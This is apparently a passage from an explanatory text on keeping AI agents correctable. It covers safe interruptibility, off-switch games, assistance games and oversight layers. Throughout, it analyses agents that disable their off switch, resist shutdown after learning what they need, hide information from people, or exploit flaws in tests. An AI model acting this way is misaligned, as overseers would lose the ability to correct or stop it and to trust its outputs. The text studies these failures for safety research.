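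The need to keep exploring also limits how reliable the off switch can be during training. One schedule that meets the proof's conditions sets $\theta_t=1-c/\log t$. With $c=1$, the agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. A smaller $c$ makes the switch more reliable but gives the agent fewer chances to learn what happens without an interruption.

An agent that plans needs a model of its environment. If it learns that model from records that include people shutting it down, it can predict a shutdown and choose a plan that prevents it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that an idealized planner can be safely interruptible, but only on average over time, in environments without randomness, and with interruptions kept outside its model. They leave open whether all methods that adjust a policy directly, including those developers usually use for RLVR, can be safely interruptible.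 Having several agents makes the problem harder because each may also learn from interruptions of the others, as El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) point out in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

Suppose the coding agent's training system shuts down long attempts during maintenance and scores them 0. Training will then discourage long attempts, however good the work was. Discarding those attempts is reasonable if the shutdowns are random. But if a supervisor stops attempts that are going badly, discarding them introduces a different bias. A risky approach that succeeds half the time would have a perfect record once its failures were discarded, and would look better than a careful approach that succeeds 80% of the time.

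The developer therefore has to decide what each interruption means. Rain and maintenance say nothing about the quality of the agent's work, so training should ignore them. A supervisor who stops the agent from deleting a database is giving information about the task, and training should use it. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is already correct. If it isn't, a safely interruptible agent learns nothing from the supervisor's objection and will try to delete the database again when nobody is watching. (An agent that is uncertain about its goal might have a reason to accept the objection, which is a different approach.)

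### Choosing a form of correction

| Correction | Where it fits | Human time in the experiments | Sign that it has stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise and blame | The supervisor can judge actions within seconds but may be unable to perform them | Two minutes per behaviour with COACH, ten minutes per agent with *GUIDE* | Old mistakes return as feedback tapers off, or the agent prolongs tasks to collect praise |
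| Takeover | The supervisor can do the task, and mistakes are recoverable | 1 to 6 hours per task with HIL-SERL | The agent succeeds only in episodes where a person helped |
| Blocking | Mistakes are irreversible but visible just beforehand | About 4.5 hours per game, and possibly months when dangerous actions are rare | Reward jumps after the agent enters situations missing from the Blocker's training data |
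| Interruption that training should ignore | The reason is unrelated to the agent's work | Little | The agent avoids places, times or tasks where interruptions are common |

The fitness agent makes few recommendations per user, so a coach can approve each one in advance while the number of users is small. The coding agent works too fast during training for a person to approve each command. A maintainer could instead take over a small sample of stuck attempts and finish the repairs, and the developer could train the agent to imitate the maintainer's commands. If the developer recorded these attempts as the agent's own successes, training would also reward the commands that got it stuck.

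A falling number of interventions is weak evidence that an agent is improving. If a supervisor goes from stepping in 40 times per 100 episodes to 10, the agent may have improved, but the supervisor may also be tired, or the agent may now be making its mistakes where the supervisor doesn't see them. The developer can check by running the earlier and later versions of the coding agent on the same tasks in a sandbox with no supervisor. For the fitness agent, where unsupervised trials could hurt someone, a second coach can review a random sample of the advice that the first coach let through.

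## Keeping an agent willing to be corrected

A supervisor's corrections are useful only if the agent lets them take effect. Safe interruptibility keeps an agent from learning to avoid interruptions, but it gives the agent no reason to accept them. Assistance games are meant to supply that reason by having the agent pursue a goal that only the person knows.

### The assistance game

In an assistance game, a person and an agent act in the same environment and share one reward. Researchers also call it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it with these parts:

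- a set of states, and a set of possible actions for each player
- reward parameters $\theta$, which describe the goal and which only the person knows at the start
- a probability distribution over starting states and goals
- a reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$ that both players receive, where $a^H$ is the person's action and $a^R$ the agent's

The person's policy $\pi_H(a\mid s,\theta)$ can depend on the goal $\theta$, but the agent's policy $\pi_R(a\mid h)$ can depend only on the history $h$ of states and actions. Both try to maximize the expected discounted total of $R$ over the episode, averaged over the possible goals.

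The parameters $\theta$ can be anything that specifies a task. For a coding agent, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a set of test cases.

In RLHF, the rater stands outside the environment and the agent works for good ratings. In an assistance game, the agent works for the outcome the person wants, and treats whatever the person does as evidence about what that is:

$$P(\theta\mid h_t)\propto P(\theta)\prod_{k<t}\pi_H(a^H_k\mid s_k,\theta).$$

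Suppose the fitness agent thinks a user is equally likely to be training for a race or only trying to stay healthy. A user training for a race would skip 20% of planned runs, and one only trying to stay healthy would skip 50%. If the user skips three runs in a row, the odds become $2.5^3$, or about 16 to 1, that the user is only trying to stay healthy. The agent can then suggest something gentler, even though nobody has rated its advice.

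### Why an uncertain agent defers

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues study a very small assistance game where the agent can prevent its own shutdown. The agent is considering one action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to a person by proposing the action and letting them approve it or switch the agent off.

Suppose the action is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. The person knows which value is correct, but makes the wrong decision with probability $e$.

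| Agent's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who is always right | +1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Defer to a person with error rate $e$ | $1-e$ | $-2e$ | $0.6-1.4e$ |

Deferring is the best choice as long as $e$ is below 3/7, or about 43%.

More generally, let $U$ be the unknown value of the action. An agent that decides alone can expect at most $\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],0\}$. If it instead defers to a person who approves exactly the good actions, it can expect $\mathbb{E}[\max\{U,0\}]$, which is never smaller and is larger whenever the action could turn out either good or bad. So the agent has a reason to leave its off switch working.

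This reason gets weaker as the agent becomes more confident. If the action is good with probability 0.9, acting at once is worth 0.7 and deferring is worth $0.9-1.1e$, so the agent defers only when the person errs less than 18% of the time. If the probability is 0.99, the limit is 2%. An agent that is certain gains nothing by deferring, and any chance of human error is a reason to act alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example where acting alone is right: a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on just five statistics.

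Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making an agent less certain than the evidence warrants, in order to get more deference, makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

### When the reward comes from the environment

The off-switch result requires the agent to treat the person's decision as information about the goal. If the agent treats a shutdown as a random event, deferring only adds a chance of losing the action's value. Suppose the action is worth 0.7 on average and the agent expects the person to stop it half the time, regardless of whether the action is good. Deferring is then worth 0.35, so the agent does better by disabling the switch.

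An agent trained on environmental reward can end up in the same position. Suppose 60% of the coding agent's patches are sound, and the tests pass every sound patch and 10% of the unsound ones, so about 94% of passing patches are sound. The agent can merge a passing patch at once or ask a maintainer first. Assume for now that the maintainer is always right. Merging a sound patch is worth +1 and merging an unsound one is worth −2.

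| What the agent takes as its goal | Merge at once | Ask the maintainer first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging patches that pass the tests, worth 1 each | 1 | 0.94 |
| Merging sound patches, with the tests as evidence | 0.81 | 0.94 |

If the agent's goal is to pass the tests, it has nothing to learn from the maintainer, whose only effect is to reduce its reward by rejecting 6% of the passing patches. The agent has a reason to ask the maintainer if it instead treats the tests as evidence about the goal, as long as the maintainer's error rate is below about 12%.

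For the agent to treat the signal as evidence, its designer has to build:

1. A range of possible goals that includes the intended one. For example, the maintainers might want a patch that fixes the bug without changing how other programs call the code.
2. A model of how the signal depends on the goal, including the ways it goes wrong. Inverse reward design provides a model like this for a written reward.
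3. A model of how people behave when they have a given goal, including their mistakes.
4. A way of choosing actions by their average value over the remaining goals, taking into account what the agent could learn by waiting.

Ordinary reward maximization uses none of these. The training algorithm makes whatever behavior earned measured reward more likely, and nothing in it represents the possibility that the measurement was wrong. Adding uncertainty to the reward isn't enough because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, an agent that can't learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if the reward were the average of the possible rewards. A developer could penalize the agent for ignoring objections, but that would only add another measured signal.

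### Errors in the agent's model of the goal

People most need an off switch when the designer has made a mistake, which may be in the agent's model of the goal. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game with a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2-52\theta$. The person knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, while the agent initially gives each value equal probability. But in 10% of games, a sign error in the code makes the agent calculate the risky action's value as $2+52\theta$.

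The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the person recommends, because its formula always gives that action at least 2 points. In one game in twenty, the agent is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, so the person loses 50 points. These losses average 2.5 points per game, which is more than the person can gain from the other games.

Letting the person order a shutdown before the loss occurs doesn't help. According to the faulty formula, continuing is better for either value of $\theta$, so the agent can only interpret the order as a human mistake. A fitness agent programmed to treat a higher resting heart rate as healthier might dismiss a user's complaints in the same way.

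A hard-coded shutdown that overrides the agent's calculation works better. The person recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the agent takes the risky path anyway. This yields an average of 0.9 points. But if the agent can find a path that avoids the states where the shutdown works, the large losses return.

Carey also considers rewarding the agent for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, even working agents shut themselves down, and the person gains nothing. This violates the requirement in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that an agent should neither block its shutdown nor force it. If the reward equals what the agent expected to get by continuing, the agent accepts shutdown when avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off than leaving the button alone, and avoids the button when doing so brings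 any small benefit.

A sign error is an extreme case, but Carey argues that a wrong prior could do the same damage. The off-switch theorem assumes that the agent interprets evidence correctly, which a serious bug would prevent. Developers should therefore have a shutdown mechanism that works even if the agent's model of the goal is wrong, and that is small enough to check thoroughly.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions two further assumptions of the theorem, that the agent maximizes expected value and that it is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can reasonably refuse free information because the information might be misleading. Exact updating also takes too much computation for most real problems.

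The other assumption is that the agent receives the person's decision correctly. Neth considers an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel whose value to its user could be anything from −10 to 90, with equal probability. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Because the advantage is so small, the assistant does better by booking without asking if it mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, more than about 1.2% of the time.

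### Whether deference lasts

The original game has only one round, so an agent loses no future opportunities by switching off. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* considers a version with 100 rounds and two possible actions. If the person rejects the first action and orders a shutdown, the agent learns that this action is bad, but it can do better by staying on and proposing the other one. The post suggests letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down". The agent then knows that a shutdown order means no available action is worth taking.

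Long plans are also harder for people to judge, so the agent has less reason to trust their decisions. Asking about one small step at a time makes the decisions easier, but an assistant that asked before picking up each mug would be useless. A commenter on the post objects that people can't necessarily judge small steps safely either, since someone approving individual bits sent over the internet has no idea what they will do.

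The agent may also have other ways to learn the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the person's decision is the only source of information in their game. If the agent had another source, it might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself. In the earlier example, an agent that could find out whether its action was good would get 0.6, while deferring to a person with a 10% error rate would give it only 0.46. Environmental reward worsens this problem because an agent with tests or sensors can learn a great deal without asking anyone.

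Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an agent whose flawed model of human values leads it to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People try to shut it down, pointing out that it doesn't yet know the colour. The agent asks for the colour and then resists the shutdown, because its uncertainty gave it a reason to learn from people but not to let them replace its goal.

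Stuart Russell, who helped develop the off-switch game, replied that a procedure for learning human values is much easier to write than the values themselves. Yudkowsky agreed that this is progress but said it doesn't help with shutdown if the procedure arrives at the wrong values. Russell also argued that the agent would eventually allow the shutdown, because it starts from a weak prior and learns gradually.

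If the intended goal is among the agent's candidates and the agent interprets the evidence correctly, it will learn the right goal and people will have little reason to stop it. So the dispute is largely about the problem Carey raises, which is errors in the agent's model. Uncertainty about the goal is useful while the agent is still learning, but it can't be the safeguard against a model that leads the agent to the wrong conclusion.

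An agent can't finish learning a goal that keeps changing. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which the goal may change every round and only the person sees it. The agent sees the person's action, responds, and then sees the reward. A fitness agent is in this position if the user knows each morning whether an old injury hurts, but the agent sees only a request for a short session. However much past data the agent has, it still needs to pay attention to that day's request.

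Their algorithms earn at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a per-round shortfall that shrinks with experience. Halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the person and agent agree on a code beforehand. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than that share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The guarantees require the person to follow an algorithm too, and they assume that the agent's earlier actions don't influence the person's later goals.

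### When each side knows something the other doesn't

A coding agent may know more about its patch than the maintainer does, while the maintainer knows more about the computers that will run it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when each knows something the other doesn't, it can be a mistake for the agent to always defer, even if the person is perfectly rational.

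In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether its code is the old or new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files stay) | +5 |

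If the agent always asks, the user does best by approving on version 2.0 and refusing on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. Under the best pair of policies, the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which raises the average to 1.75. An agent that shares the user's goal will therefore sometimes act without asking the user.

Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can always defer without loss if the user knows everything relevant that the agent knows. In the example, showing the user which type of code it is would raise the average to 2. If the agent knows everything relevant that the user knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the user more information, giving the agent less, or allowing limited communication between them can make the agent defer less often. More information never lowers the best achievable payoff, but a developer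 who adds a partial summary of the agent's logs should check whether the agent still defers as often.

Garber and colleagues cite work showing that an agent in an assistance game can also have a reason to hide information by tampering with what the person sees, even though the two share a goal.

*Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent will shut down whenever an attentive person would want it to, under four conditions. The agent's observations must reveal the person's values, the agent must be able to carry out the shutdown, the person must never ask for an unnecessary one, and the agent must know what the person has observed. The guarantee comes from accurate knowledge, because an agent that meets the first condition has no uncertainty about the person's values.

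### AssistanceZero

Solving an assistance game usually takes too much computation, because the agent has to plan for every goal the person might have. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identify a class of games that become easy to solve because the person's first action can reveal their goal, provided they choose it for that purpose and the agent interprets it that way. They tested this on a simple block-building task.

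Laidlaw and colleagues studied a much larger problem, a version of Minecraft in which a player builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The building space has 1,100 positions and ten block types, which allows more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. Both players gain 1 point when either places or removes a block correctly, and lose 1 when either does so incorrectly.

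An assistant trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the goal and the player's next action, and a separate search program similar to AlphaZero's uses those predictions to choose actions. The training program has the plan of each house, so it can compute the reward and correct the network's predictions.

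The researchers tested the assistants on new houses with two kinds of simulated player. One imitated recorded human play, and the other combined imitation with planning and came closer to the speed of real people.

| Simulated player | Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
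| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | Trained to imitate a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often removed the rest of the same mistake.

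The study has no full comparison with RLHF, partly because raters would struggle to judge whether a single step left is better than a step up. The assistant also had no off switch to protect, and its training houses came from the same collection as the test houses. The study provides good evidence that an agent can infer a complicated goal and act on corrections, but it doesn't address Carey's case of an agent whose model excludes the right goal.

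The best version of PPO was rewarded only for blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the player from building in order to place more of the blocks. A developer who rewards an agent for its own measured contribution takes the same risk.

They also propose a version for coding agents. In each training episode, the goal would be to pass that episode's own set of test cases, some of them hidden from a simulated user. The agent would have a reason to ask questions and look for bugs the user had missed. This would add much of what RLVR lacks, because the agent would train on many different goals and have to find out which one applied. But the hidden tests would define success in each episode, so the agent could still learn to exploit any flaws the tests share across episodes.

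### The Oversight Game

Some methods make an agent defer to humans without relying on its uncertainty about the goal. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives the agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority. These include deference and keeping the off switch available, and task reward comes last, so no amount of task reward can make up for disobeying a shutdown order.

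Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, leave a trained agent unchanged and add a small decision layer around it. At each step, the agent's policy proposes an action. The layer then chooses to play (carry out the action) or ask, while the person simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee. If the layer asks and the person oversees, the person can replace the action or shut the agent down. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

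In the main version, the layer and the person share the reward

$$R=-\lambda\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{unsafe action}\}-c_{\text{ask}}\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{ask}\}-c_{\text{over}}\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{oversee}\},$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. One experiment used a penalty of 50 for an unsafe action and a cost of 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If oversight always prevents the unsafe action, it is worth the cost whenever the chance of that action is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%.

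The central theorem applies to Markov potential games, in which a single function $\Phi$ measures what either player gains by changing policy. The total reward that each side can expect is then

$$V_{\text{AI}}=\Phi+U_{\text{AI}}(\pi_H),\qquad V_H=\Phi+U_H(\pi_{\text{AI}}).$$

Suppose the layer gains by switching from asking to playing in one state. The term $U_{\text{AI}}$ depends only on the person's policy, so $\Phi$ must have risen. If the switch doesn't lower $U_H$, the person can't be worse off. Overman and Bayati call this condition the ask-burden assumption, meaning the person gets no separate benefit from being asked.

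Both conditions hold when the two sides share the same reward, but the theorem then adds very little, because their values are equal anyway. If each side's reward can differ from a shared reward by up to $\kappa$ at each step, the person can lose up to $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. With $\kappa=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, that is 40 points, nearly as much as the penalty for an unsafe action.

Overman and Bayati also prove that if any pair of policies is completely safe, one of the safe pairs needs the least oversight, and neither side can reduce that oversight alone and stay safe. But the pair in which the layer always plays and the person always trusts is also stable. If the person never oversees, asking brings a penalty and changes nothing, and the same is true of overseeing if the layer never asks. So a proof that training reaches a stable pair doesn't guarantee that the pair is safe.

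In the experiments, training found safe behaviour. The researchers added lava to a grid world after the original policy had been trained, and the policy walked through it. At first, the layer asked about half the time and a simulated overseer oversaw about half the time. Violations fell to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. The overseer only had to recognize danger, because each intervention replaced the proposed action with a random safe one.

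The other experiment used 144 tasks with tools such as email, payments and smart locks, based on instructions that left out important details. One language model with 30 billion parameters learned to act as the layer, and another learned to act as the person. After training, the layer asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the simulated person oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. No real people took part, and the researchers had labelled the risky steps in advance.

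The layer learns to ask because unsafe actions lower its reward. This is still environmental reward, so it has the weaknesses of whatever detects the unsafe actions. The coding agent's developer could list deleting data, changing permissions and contacting outside systems as unsafe, but the reward wouldn't train the layer to ask about a hazard missing from the list. A maintainer can look for missing hazards by reviewing a random sample of the steps where the layer didn't ask. The person also can't override an action when the layer chooses to play, so the agent still needs a separate way to be stopped.
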